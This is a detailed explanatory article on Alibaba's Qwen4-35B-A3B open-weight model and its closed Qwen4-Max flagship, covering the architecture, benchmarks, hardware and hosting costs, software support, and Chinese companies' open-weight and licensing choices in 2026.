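Qwen4 avoids most of this overhead by combining two other kinds of attention. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the design in detail for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 48 layers in groups of four. The 35B model uses the same kinds of layer, though its dimensions may differ.

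The first three layers in each group use linear attention. Each keeps a fixed-size grid of numbers instead of a record of every token. For each new token, the layer fades some of the grid's old contents, updates the part most related to the token, and reads out the values used in the next step. The grids of all 36 such layers in Flash-Next take up roughly 0.1 GB by calculation, whether the text is one page long or a thousand. However, a fixed-size grid can't hold every detail of a long text, so an account number from 300 pages earlier may be lost.

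The fourth layer in each group can recover such details. It uses sparse attention, which stores a record of every token but reads only a few. A small component called an indexer scores blocks of earlier text by their relevance to the current token, and the layer reads the highest-scoring blocks, up to 2,048 tokens in total. In a text of 200,000 tokens, that is about 1%. Once a text exceeds 2,048 tokens, further length adds little work apart from the indexer's scoring.

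Sparse attention saves time but not much memory, because a layer has to keep every block in case it is needed later. Flash-Next saves memory by using such layers only once in every four. The records of a million tokens would take up about 25 GB at 16 bits per number, based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, compared with about 98 GB if all 48 layers kept them. Even 25 GB is a lot for a home computer, although the model supports a million tokens.

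The speed gain also depends on software. SemiAnalysis warns that the theoretical savings of sparse attention are a poor guide to actual speed, because finding the right blocks and reading them from scattered places in memory takes time. The programs that run Qwen4 models may therefore get faster over the next few months without any change to the weights.

Alibaba also changed how layers pass information to each other. In a standard model, all layers share one list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its result to it. Qwen4 has a wider stream, with four parallel branches in Flash-Next. A read gate controls how much of each number a layer takes in, and its settings depend on the token. A simpler write gate uses one setting per branch to control how much of the layer's result is added to that branch.

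With several branches, a later layer can pick up information from an earlier one without everything in between mixed in. Alibaba says the gates give the network finer control and keep training stable. They are meant to improve answers with little extra computation, and they don't save memory or make the model faster. SemiAnalysis says the write gate is simpler because finer control there would add computation for little benefit.

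### The lookup table

The table stores information about short sequences of tokens, or n-grams. Kellogg uses the example "New York City", treating each word as one token. When the model reaches "City", it takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City". A fixed formula turns each sequence into eight row numbers. The model fetches those 16 rows, each containing 128 numbers, and joins them into one list of 2,048 numbers. That list goes into the attention step near the start of the network.

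The model learns the contents of the rows in training, like its other weights, and a person can't simply read a meaning from a row. There are far more possible sequences than the about 160 million rows, so different sequences sometimes share a row. But two sequences will very rarely share all eight of their rows, so the model can usually tell them apart.

Finding a row in the table takes almost no computation, while an expert multiplies its input by millions of weights. The table therefore lets Alibaba add 20.5 billion parameters to the model without noticeably increasing the computation per token.

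The table also needs little fast memory. For each token, the model reads only 2,048 of its 20.5 billion numbers, about 4 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An ordinary solid-state drive can supply that, so the table doesn't have to fit on the graphics card. 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, attributes the model's low hardware requirements mainly to this. Keeping the experts on a drive would be far too slow, because the model needs about 3 billion of the main network's parameters for every token.

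DeepSeek had already published a similar idea under the name Engram. Kellogg sees such tables as a step towards very small models that do their reasoning in fast memory and look up obscure knowledge elsewhere. Qwen4's table is a modest step because it responds only to the last two or three tokens. It can supply what the model has learned about the phrase "New York City" but can't look up the answer to a whole question. The reports on the release give no scores for the model without its table, so it's hard to judge how much the table helps.

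Finally, the drafting module speeds up writing. It predicts the next few tokens, and the main network checks all the predictions in one pass instead of producing the tokens one at a time. When Flash-Next drafts three tokens, each pass produces an average of 3.24 tokens out of a possible four, according to SemiAnalysis. The gain on a home computer can be much smaller. In Hugging Face's test of the 35B model on an Apple M5, drafting made it only 22% faster, according to Faisal. One likely reason is that different tokens need different experts, so the computer has to read more weights to check several at once.

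### How it compares with similar models

Alibaba published results on 12 benchmarks and compared the model with three others:

- Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model it will replace for many users
- Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose main network is 3.6 times as large
- Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 21 November

智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Inkling 2 Mini on 11 of 12 tests and tied on the other. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10, including Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. It beat Flash-Next on six.

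The Chinese headlines about a small model that outperforms or rivals far larger ones are therefore half right. The scores against Flash-Next vary a great deal by test:

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | medical reasoning | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | harder software engineering | 16.1 | 27.1 |

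The new model also did better at automating tasks and at understanding charts and video. It did worse on Terminal-Bench 4.1, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and APEX Agents v1.1 (which tests professional work). The larger model seems to keep its advantage mostly on difficult problems. This may be because better training makes up for size less well on hard problems than on familiar kinds of work, but a dozen tests are too few to be sure.

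These are Alibaba's own results, but an outside test points the same way. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-35B-A3B 25 points on its Intelligence Index at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 20 for both Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. (Qwen3.8-Max's 58 points in August came from an older version of the index, so the 25 says nothing about the distance to that model.)

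The new model improves on Qwen3.8-27B more in cost than in scores. Artificial Analysis calculated that it costs an average of $0.55 per task, about a sixth as much as Qwen3.8-27B. Inkling 2 Mini costs $0.59, so Alibaba has roughly caught up with that competitor on cost and moved ahead of it on quality.

智东西 also tried the model, asking for a 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle. The background had convincing depth, but the bird and bicycle looked flat. When asked for an animated image based on a news photograph, the model couldn't produce an image file and instead wrote a web page with a simplified cartoon of the scene. Although two prompts prove little, they illustrate that "multimodal" here means the model can interpret pictures but can make them only by writing code.

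### The distance to Qwen4-Max

DeepSWE v1.1 offers the clearest comparison between the open and closed Qwen4 models, because Alibaba reported scores for both on the same version. The benchmark measures whether a model completes a programming task from start to finish. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and the open Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8, so the open model would fail about 14 more tasks out of 100.

That gap is surprisingly small for a model with about a seventieth of the parameters in its main network, but it would matter more in long jobs. Suppose a job consists of five tasks of this difficulty that must all succeed, and that failures are independent. Qwen4-Max would finish about 25% of such jobs without help, and Qwen4-35B-A3B about 9%. Alibaba advertises Qwen4-Max for this kind of long, unattended work.

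DeepSWE probably also makes the open model look closer to the flagship than it generally is. The open model gets 82% of Qwen4-Max's score on DeepSWE, but only 59% of Flash-Next's score on FrontierCode-AA 2.0. It seems safe to assume that Qwen4-Max does at least as well there as Flash-Next, so the open model probably gets at most 59% of the flagship's score.

The gap also appears large on Terminal-Bench, where Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 21.2. But Qwen4-Max was tested on version 4.0 and Qwen4-35B-A3B on version 4.1, so some of the 27-point difference may come from changes to the test.

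Alibaba's prices for the 35B model and Qwen4-Max differ far more than the models' DeepSWE scores. The 35B model costs 0.4 yuan (about $0.06) per million input tokens and 2.4 yuan (about $0.36) per million output tokens. Qwen4-Max costs about 25 times as much for input and 12 times as much for output. When a computer can check the work, as with code that has good tests, a customer could let the small model try several times and still pay less than for one attempt by Qwen4-Max. Repeated attempts don't help with work that a person has to check, or with problems the small model can't solve at all.

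### What the open release leaves out

Alibaba did not publish the training data or the training code, as Faisal notes. Developers can still train Qwen4-35B-A3B further, which could make it very good at a narrow job, perhaps better at it than Qwen4-Max. But further training is unlikely to give a model with 3 billion active parameters the general ability of Qwen4-Max.

Developers might try to close the gap through distillation, training the small model on answers from Qwen4-Max. The Apache licence does not give them the right to do so, because it covers the small model's weights, while Alibaba's API terms govern how customers may use Qwen4-Max's answers. Developers can use the output of Qwen4-35B-A3B to train other models, since Apache 2.0 does not restrict the use of a model's output.

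Distillation also works less well without the weights. Someone who has them can record the probability the large model gives to every possible next token. If the model writes "large", the probabilities might show that "big" was almost as likely and "purple" was not. A customer who gets only the finished answer sees just the chosen word, and needs many more answers to learn the same thing. Alibaba can use the full probabilities if it wants to teach its own small models with Qwen4-Max.

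## What changes for people who run models themselves

Most people who run models at home lose nothing directly from Alibaba's decision, because Qwen4-Max is far too big for their computers. They mostly use Ollama, llama.cpp (a program for running quantised models on ordinary machines) or, on Macs, Apple's MLX software. Organisations with their own servers typically use vLLM or SGLang, and a few of them could have run Qwen4-Max had Alibaba released the weights. Customers of third-party hosts don't need their own hardware, but they can now buy access to Qwen4-Max only from Alibaba.

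### How much memory the weights need

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, the main network of Qwen4-Max takes up 2.4 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1.2 terabytes. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors (GPUs), which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, holds only 1.13 terabytes.

The actual memory requirement is higher because NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also stores a scaling factor for every 16 weights. This brings the average to about 4.5 bits per weight and the total to 1.35 terabytes. The lookup table also adds 164 gigabytes at 4 bits, though it can be stored in cheaper memory. The GPUs also need memory for the texts they are processing.

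| Hardware | GPU memory | 2.4 trillion parameters at 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 H200s | 1.13 TB | too small | too small |
| One server with 8 B200s | 1.44 TB | barely fits | too small |
| One server with 8 B300s or AMD MI355Xs | 2.3 TB | fits | too small |
| Two servers with 8 B200s each | 2.88 TB | fits | fits |

This calculation matches the stated requirements for Qwen3.8-Max, whose main network is the same size. vLLM's developers (2026) say Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two servers with B300 or MI355X GPUs, or one for a 4-bit version.

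Having few active parameters does not reduce the memory a model needs. A hobbyist could keep most of the weights on a drive and load the experts as needed, but at 4 bits the 71 billion active parameters come to about 35 gigabytes per token. If a fast drive supplied all of that at 10 gigabytes a second, each token would take 3.5 seconds and a 500-word answer about 40 minutes, not counting any reasoning beforehand. So home users could not have run Qwen4-Max usefully even if its weights had been open.

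### What fits on a home computer

Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small model whose weights Alibaba released in December, is about a seventieth the size of Qwen4-Max. Its main network has 35 billion parameters, which need 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Several news reports say the model runs in 18 gigabytes, which looks like that figure plus a little for working memory.

The resemblance is a coincidence, because the 18 gigabytes refer to a 3-bit version. By the simple sum, 3 bits should take only 13.1 gigabytes. Unsloth's guide to Qwen4 lists the actual sizes of its files without the lookup table, which it assumes is on a solid-state drive:

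| Nominal bits per weight | Simple sum for 35 billion parameters | Unsloth's files |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 GB | 11.9–16.1 GB |
| 3 | 13.1 GB | 17.2–19.4 GB |
| 4 | 17.5 GB | 20.5–24.7 GB |
| 6 | 26.3 GB | 29.2–30.5 GB |
| 8 | 35.0 GB | 40.5 GB |

The files include the drafting module, which accounts for 0.5 to 1.7 gigabytes of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from parts of the network that Unsloth stores more precisely because quantisation degrades them most. Unsloth's "3-bit" files average close to 4 bits per weight.

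The model also needs working memory. For a device with 18 gigabytes, Unsloth suggests one of its smaller 3-bit versions, but only with short texts. For 24 gigabytes, it suggests a 4-bit version. It warns that these suggestions are not full memory requirements. 智东西 correctly lists the Mac mini and MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes among the computers that can run the model, but the operating system and other programs also need some of that memory.

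Memory use depends about as much on where the lookup table is kept as on the number of bits. The table takes up roughly 20 gigabytes, so software that loads it into memory instead of reading it from a drive can double the memory requirement. That may explain why Local Model Watch's *「Qwen4-35B-A3B-MLX-AD-4bit」マルチモーダル対応のMoEモデル* (2026), a Japanese page about one 4-bit version for Macs, recommends at least 48 gigabytes. Buyers should check which method their software uses before relying on the 18-gigabyte figure.

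Consumer hardware can also limit how much text the model handles. The model supports about a million tokens, but a Korean PyTorch forum guide to Qwen4-35B-A3B gives a recipe for the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, that allows only 32,768. The recipe uses SGLang and a third-party 4-bit version, and needs about 27 gigabytes of the computer's ordinary memory for the table. A developer quoted by 智东西 used other software and got 84.8 tokens a second with 200,000 tokens of context, on an RTX 3090 and a second card, an RTX 5060 Ti.

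The same report gives a speed of 123.3 tokens a second, several times faster than people read, for a 4-bit version on a single RTX 3090, a card from 2020. Generating a million tokens would take about two and a quarter hours. If the whole computer draws 450 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 15 cents, compared with 36 cents for a million output tokens from Alibaba's API. Few people would buy a graphics card for such a small saving. Home users have other reasons to run models themselves, such as keeping confidential documents and source code off outside cloud services, which 自由時報 also mentions.

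### Which software supports Qwen4

Launch-day reports listed all the popular programs as compatible. TechNode, for example, named vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX. This is broadly right, but on 6 December support was much more complete in some than in others.

vLLM had no numbered release that supported Qwen4. Users had to run the development version of its code or a special Docker image, a package that contains the program and everything it needs. SGLang also offered a special image, but its developers had not yet merged the Qwen4 code into the main version. Both projects published instructions for running the model on one GPU. A hobbyist can install a special image in minutes, but a company that allows only tested releases on its servers would have to wait.

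Qwen3.8-Max reused the architecture of Qwen3.5, so vLLM could run it from the first day with its existing model code. Qwen4 needs new code for its sparse attention and lookup table.

Home users got a numbered release sooner. The developers of llama.cpp added the model in version 1.1.1, released on 4 December, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026). But Unsloth found that requests to llama.cpp's server fail with an error if they use one particular setting to turn reasoning off. Unsloth reproduced the error on a gaming card, a Mac and a small NVIDIA computer, and recommends a different setting.

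Ollama's support was also still changing. The model card, as quoted by らぼまる, lists Ollama among the programs that support the Qwen4 architecture. But a few days after the launch, a test version of Ollama changed the reasoning controls that the program advertises for Qwen4, according to Ainaptic's *Ollama updates Qwen4 controls in a preview release* (2026). People who had already built something on those controls might have to adjust it. Such problems are common in the first weeks after a new architecture comes out.

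### What organisations with their own servers lose

The clearest loss is control over data. For a hospital or defence contractor that will not send its requests to Alibaba, the best available Qwen flagship is still Qwen3.8-Max.

An organisation with its own copy also decides when to change models. Suppose a bank takes three months to check how a model handles loan documents. If the bank has downloaded the weights, it can keep running exactly the model it checked for as long as it likes. If it uses a hosted model, it has to repeat some of the work when Alibaba updates or retires that model.

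Losing the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on one's own data, matters to fewer organisations than one might expect. Common methods of training all the weights need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because they store several extra numbers for each one. For 2.4 trillion parameters that is 38 terabytes, or 27 servers with eight B200s each. A method called LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, but the GPUs must still hold the whole model. SiliconFlow's page for the open Qwen flagship lists both fine-tuning and customers' own LoRA weights as unsupported.

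Small models are much easier to fine-tune. The Korean guide describes an example from Hugging Face's launch post in which two H200s were enough to train Qwen4-35B-A3B with LoRA to sort security alerts. The original model passed 4 of 12 test tasks. It passed 6 after 50 training updates, but only 3 after 100. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the effect well, but the result is a warning that more training does not always help. Hugging Face recommends testing several versions before choosing one.

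Few organisations seem to have run Qwen3.8-Max for themselves since Alibaba allowed it in August. The companies known to run the model mostly sell access to it, and no bank, carmaker or government office appears to have announced that it runs the model for its own use. Some may be doing so quietly, since they have little reason to tell anyone. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that few teams would be able to serve a model of this size, and the costs also suggest that few can.

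### What it costs to run a flagship

A company that sends 100 requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens of documents, and gets answers of 20,000 tokens including the reasoning, would use 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a day. At Qwen4-Max's prices, it would pay $15 for the input and $9 for the output, or $24 a day.

If the company wants to run Qwen3.8-Max itself, it can rent the hardware. Vultr's page on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B describes a setup with two B200 servers, and Vultr rents B200s from $3.50 per GPU per hour. At that rate, the 16 GPUs cost $1,344 a day, 56 times as much as the API. Running a 4-bit version on one server would halve the cost, if the model fits.

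| | Qwen4-Max through the API | Qwen3.8-Max on one rented B200 server | Qwen3.8-Max on two rented B200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | chosen by Alibaba | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Cost per day | $24 | $672 | $1,344 |
| Cost per 30 days | $720 | $20,160 | $40,320 |
| Usage at which renting costs the same as the API | – | 28 times the example | 56 times the example |

The comparison flatters the servers. They run an older model without vision, and someone has to maintain them.

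A busy company could reach the break-even point, though. At 56 times the usage in the example, it would process 672 million tokens a day, or about 7,800 a second around the clock. The scale of Vultr's speed chart goes up to about 23,000 tokens a second, so two servers might handle the load. But if the employees all work the same ten hours, the average rises to almost 19,000 a second, near the top of that scale. Speed also depends on the mix of input and output, and the company's mix may differ from the one in Vultr's test.

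The API costs even less for agents, because much of their input is cached. If 80% of the company's input were cached, its bill would fall from $24 to $12.60 a day. The company would then need 107 times as much usage to break even on two rented servers. Caching would also reduce the load on its own servers, but not their rent.

Owning servers instead of renting them could lower the cost over several years, especially for an organisation that already has suitable ones. But for most companies, self-hosting a flagship model is so expensive that only a strong need for control would justify it.

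The small model needs far less hardware, but Alibaba's API is still usually cheaper than running it yourself. On one H200, the model generates about 330 tokens a second for a single user, or about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests, according to a Japanese summary of Hugging Face's Qwen4 post. That is about 42 tokens a second per request, so one GPU could serve a small office. At $3 an hour, renting the GPU would cost $72 a day, while Alibaba would charge $1.32 for the daily API usage in the example.

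The 4-bit version of the flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, seems to lose little quality. Inferact, a company that works with the vLLM project, compared its own 4-bit version with the official 8-bit one on two mathematics tests. The 4-bit version scored slightly higher on both, with 90.4% against 89.6% on school problems and 92.2% against 87.8% on competition problems. The second difference is 4 answers out of 90, so it is probably chance. Inferact reported no results for long programming tasks, which could suffer more from quantisation than short mathematics problems do.

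### Who hosted Qwen3.8-Max, and at what price

Customers who could not afford such servers could buy access from a company that had them. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* tracks four providers of the open weights: Fireworks, DigitalOcean, Modal and Alibaba Cloud. SiliconFlow and Together AI, which it does not list, also offer the model.

DigitalOcean and SiliconFlow list the same prices as Alibaba for new input and for output. Together AI charges slightly more, according to Maxim AI's price directory, *Compare Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B with other models*.

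| Provider and model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | 1 million tokens |
| DigitalOcean, open weights | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | 262,144 tokens |
| SiliconFlow, open weights | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | about 1.05 million tokens |
| Together AI, open weights | $2.50 | not listed | $6.25 | not listed |
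| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $0.075 | $4.50 | 1 million tokens |

Competition between hosts hardly lowered prices, although DeepLearning.AI had expected it to. DigitalOcean's discount on cached input is the only one in the table. It lowers the bill by 3% for a typical agent, which uses seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. The licence may be part of the reason, because large hosts have to negotiate terms with Alibaba and may be paying it a fee. The model is also expensive to run, so perhaps the hosts had little room to cut prices.

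Alibaba made the bigger price cut when it launched the closed Qwen4-Max. The company in the example would pay $32 a day for the open Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba, DigitalOcean or SiliconFlow, and $24 for Qwen4-Max. The closed flagship is cheaper so far, but no other host can undercut Alibaba if it later raises the price.

Hosts also gave customers other choices. DeepLearning.AI notes that customers could pick a provider that keeps none of their data. An American company could use DigitalOcean without sending anything to a Chinese provider. Fireworks AI offers *Qwen 3.8 Max* either by the token or on GPUs reserved for one customer. The reserved GPUs suit organisations that want some of the separation of a private server without operating one. No host can offer these options for Qwen4-Max because Alibaba kept its weights closed.

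However, hosts had the best version of Alibaba's flagship for only three weeks, until the September update. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Alibaba Cloud as the only provider of that update. It now labels the update deprecated and suggests Qwen4 Max instead. The label means Artificial Analysis tests the model less often, and Alibaba may well keep selling it for some time. The hosts can keep offering the August weights whatever Alibaba decides.

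### How local users reacted

People who run models at home mostly welcomed Qwen4-35B-A3B, at least in the posts that reached the press. 智东西 quotes one who planned to download it first thing in the morning and another who called it the Christmas present they wanted most. A third, who ran it on two old V100 cards at 79.5 tokens a second, found it absurdly fast and thought it still had a lot of room for improvement. Another developer used it to make a pixelated 3D scene of trees and thought the result was clearly better than Inkling 2 Mini's.

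A reporter selected these posts from X, and people who post on launch day tend to be enthusiasts. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model had over 2,400 likes and 46 discussions at one point. That indicates a lot of interest, but a like does not show whether someone ran the model or was satisfied with it.

The developers who asked for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen4 model are still waiting. DeepLearning.AI considered Qwen3.8-27B easily the most capable model for a consumer computer when it came out, though its reasoning sometimes ran too long.

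In August, DeepLearning.AI called it disappointing that the open weights of Qwen3.8-Max lacked some abilities of Alibaba's hosted version, and described the 27B model as a fun consolation prize. Of the two, home users could run only the 27B model. They would lose far more if Alibaba also stopped releasing small models than they did when it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

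## What it means for open models from China

Three Chinese companies launched their strongest models without releasing the weights in less than three weeks: Alibaba on 16 November, Z.ai on 23 November and MiniMax on 3 December. This could be the start of a general move away from open models, or Chinese developers may be settling on open small models and restricted large ones. Alibaba's decision may also matter little, if its rivals publish the large models that it doesn't.

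### The case for each reading

The strongest argument for a retreat from open weights is financial. By the middle of 2026, Chinese models processed over 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to 钛媒体's *免费的代价* (2026), but their developers did not earn a matching income, because whoever runs a model collects the payment. The developers also increasingly depend on selling access. Z.ai earned most of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' systems, but in the first half of 2026 its platform and API brought in 86.5% of revenue. Companies that rely on selling access have much the same reason as Alibaba to keep their best models closed.

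A split by size fits Alibaba's releases well. It opened Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0 and kept Qwen4-Max closed. In August it had opened both a flagship and a 27-billion-parameter model, with conditions only on the flagship. Such a split could last, because small models attract developers and are too weak to replace the product Alibaba sells.

Moonshot's latest release suggests that rivals could fill the gap. It had put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face by 5 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, eleven days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Anyone who wanted to download a very large Chinese model in December could still do so. And if Lambert is right that developers open models to get attention, each company that closes its flagship makes the remaining open ones more noticeable, which gives other companies a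 reason to keep releasing weights.

### What each company has opened

| Company | Strongest model, early December 2026 | Its weights | Best downloadable model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | closed, no promise | Qwen3.8-Max | custom |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | Kimi K3.1 Pro | custom for Kimi K3, which it builds on |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | closed at launch, promised | GLM-5.3 | MIT, Z.ai's usual licence for open flagships |
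| MiniMax | M4 | closed at launch, promised | M3 | custom |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | open | V4.1 Flash | MIT for V4-Pro |

K3.1 Pro is the first model in Moonshot's K3.1 series, according to the launch post on the company's Kimi site. It is Kimi K3 with much more training after the first stage. When Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with "Kimi K3.1", it almost certainly meant K3.1 Pro.

The table omits Tencent and ByteDance because Artificial Analysis (2026) named no model from either company among the leaders, open or closed, in its October update of the Intelligence Index. Both have published weights before. ByteDance opened Seed-OSS-36B under Apache 2.0 in August 2025 while selling its main Doubao models as a service, which fits a pattern of opening smaller models and keeping larger ones closed. Tencent opened Hunyuan-A13B, with 80 billion parameters, in June 2025, but its licence does not cover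 the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Those releases are too old to be strong evidence of what either company would do with a flagship now.

The table so far shows little evidence of a general retreat from open weights. Alibaba is the only one of the five companies that launched its strongest model without promising the weights. Z.ai plans to publish GLM-5.4's weights after "necessary safety hardening", according to its announcement, quoted in *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026). MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights after internal and external safety evaluations, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (IT之家, 2026). The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 put the wait at several weeks in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

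A quick look at the news could suggest otherwise. The headline of Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) describes the model's weights as closed, which was true when it was published. Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed-weight model, although in October it counted K3.1 Pro as open before anyone could download it. Moonshot had already given a date for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, which may explain the difference.

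Companies now sell a model for a while before they open it, and give safety work as the reason. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also cut hacking material from the training data before publishing. Alibaba took a similar precaution with Qwen4-Max. Moonshot still published a larger model, which makes it harder to believe that safety alone kept Alibaba from publishing Qwen4-Max.

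The wait matters because new models soon replace old ones. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said on 5 December that M4.1 was already in development. Suppose MiniMax opens M4 after a month and launches M4.1 two months later. People who download M4 would have the company's best model for two months out of three. If the safety work took three months, they would never have its best model, even though MiniMax had kept its promise.

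Opening smaller models while keeping the largest closed describes Alibaba's approach better than that of the other developers. Moonshot's open flagship has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek puts no conditions on V4-Pro, and Z.ai has used the MIT licence for its open flagships since GLM-4.5. Z.ai's cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash has the same licence, so Z.ai has not reserved permissive terms for its small models. GLM-5.4 will be a better test. If Z.ai opens only a Flash version, it will be the second large developer, after Alibaba, to open a smaller model and keep the flagship closed.

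### How far the open models are from Qwen4-Max

Users lose less from Alibaba's decision to keep the weights closed if an open model can do the same work as well. Few published tests cover both Qwen4-Max and the leading open models. Their results are mixed and do not show Qwen4-Max ahead overall.

| | Qwen4-Max | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.4 | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
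| FrontierCode 2.0, run by Artificial Analysis | 26 | 25 | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, from Alibaba's launch post | 48.5 | 67.2 | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | – | 68 | – | – | 56 |
| Weights | closed | open | open | promised | promised |

FrontierCode measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change to the code. It has 132 tasks, so one percentage point is just over one task, and Qwen4-Max and K3.1 Pro are effectively tied. DeepSeek's October score is slightly higher than both. On Terminal-Bench, K3.1 Pro is almost 19 points ahead of Qwen4-Max.

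Qwen4-Max's FrontierCode score is surprisingly low, even compared with Alibaba's own open models. Alibaba reported 27.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has about a nineteenth as many parameters. The two results may come from different test runs, so we can't safely conclude that the smaller model is better. But the new Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 16.1, about 62% of Qwen4-Max's score, which is closer than one would expect if Qwen4-Max were well ahead of Flash-Next.

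On the available evidence, an organisation that can run K3.1 Pro loses little or no general coding ability by not having Qwen4-Max. It may lose some ability in particular areas, since Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch post. K3.1 Pro also needs somewhat more hardware. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would take up about 1.58 terabytes, too much for the eight-B200 server that could barely hold Qwen4-Max's main network.

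MiniMax M4 could soon be a better substitute. *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (TechNode, 2026) reports that it has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, and a context of a million tokens. IT之家 reports that it scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, the same as K3.1 Pro, and cost $1.74 per task against K3.1 Pro's $3.68. Its list prices, $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, are well below Qwen4-Max's. A company that sends 10 million input tokens and gets back 2 million output tokens a day would pay $14.20 for M4 and $24 for Qwen4-Max, assuming no discount for cached input and the same number of tokens for both models.

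Alibaba could even profit from M4, a competitor's open model. MiniMax designed it to run on several makes of hardware, including a system built from the M890, a chip by Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. Alibaba earns money if companies buy that system to run M4.

Relying on rivals is risky because so few of them are near the top. When Artificial Analysis updated its index on 27 October, K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download, V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Moonshot's release a week later raised the open-weight record by 14 points. If Moonshot changed its policy before MiniMax or Z.ai published its new flagship, the next generation of open models would have no proven successor to K3.1 Pro at that level. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights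 leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro as another leading open model, which adds an alternative to those from DeepSeek and Z.ai, but K3.1 Pro overtook it too.

Even K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. On the previous version of the index, the best open model had trailed by only 3 points. The gap widened because the new index has harder tests, and the open models did especially badly on the scientific ones. K3.1 Pro completed 34% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, while GPT-6 Astra completed 63%. M4 has since reached 43%. The best model available for science would not have been a Chinese open model even if Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen4-Max.

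### How the licences changed during 2026

Companies that publish large models have also been limiting who may sell them, and the limits apply mainly to large businesses. During the year, some limits became stricter and others looser.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| April | MiniMax M2.7 | any commercial user |
| June | MiniMax M3 | commercial products with more than $20 million in annual revenue |
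| July | Kimi K3 | companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million of revenue in 12 months |
| August | DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | nobody |
| August | Qwen3.8-Max | companies that sell access to models or work assistants, above $50 million in 12 months |
| August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | any company in those two businesses, whatever its revenue |

MiniMax relaxed its licence terms after developers objected to those for M2.7. Under the M3 licence, smaller commercial users only have to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once. Moonshot's terms for K3 exempt internal use and, like Alibaba's, require very large products to credit the model.

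The dollar thresholds are hard to compare because they apply to different kinds of revenue. MiniMax counts what the product earns. Moonshot counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, according to 虎嗅网. In 虎嗅网's examples, a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, needs no agreement. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one as soon as it begins to sell K3, even before earning anything from it. 钛媒体 instead describes Moonshot's threshold as applying to revenue from selling access to models, which would mean the cloud company needs no agreement at first. For Qwen3.8-Max, 虎嗅网 reports that Alibaba counts total revenue, including that of affiliates, which supports the stricter of the two readings in circulation.

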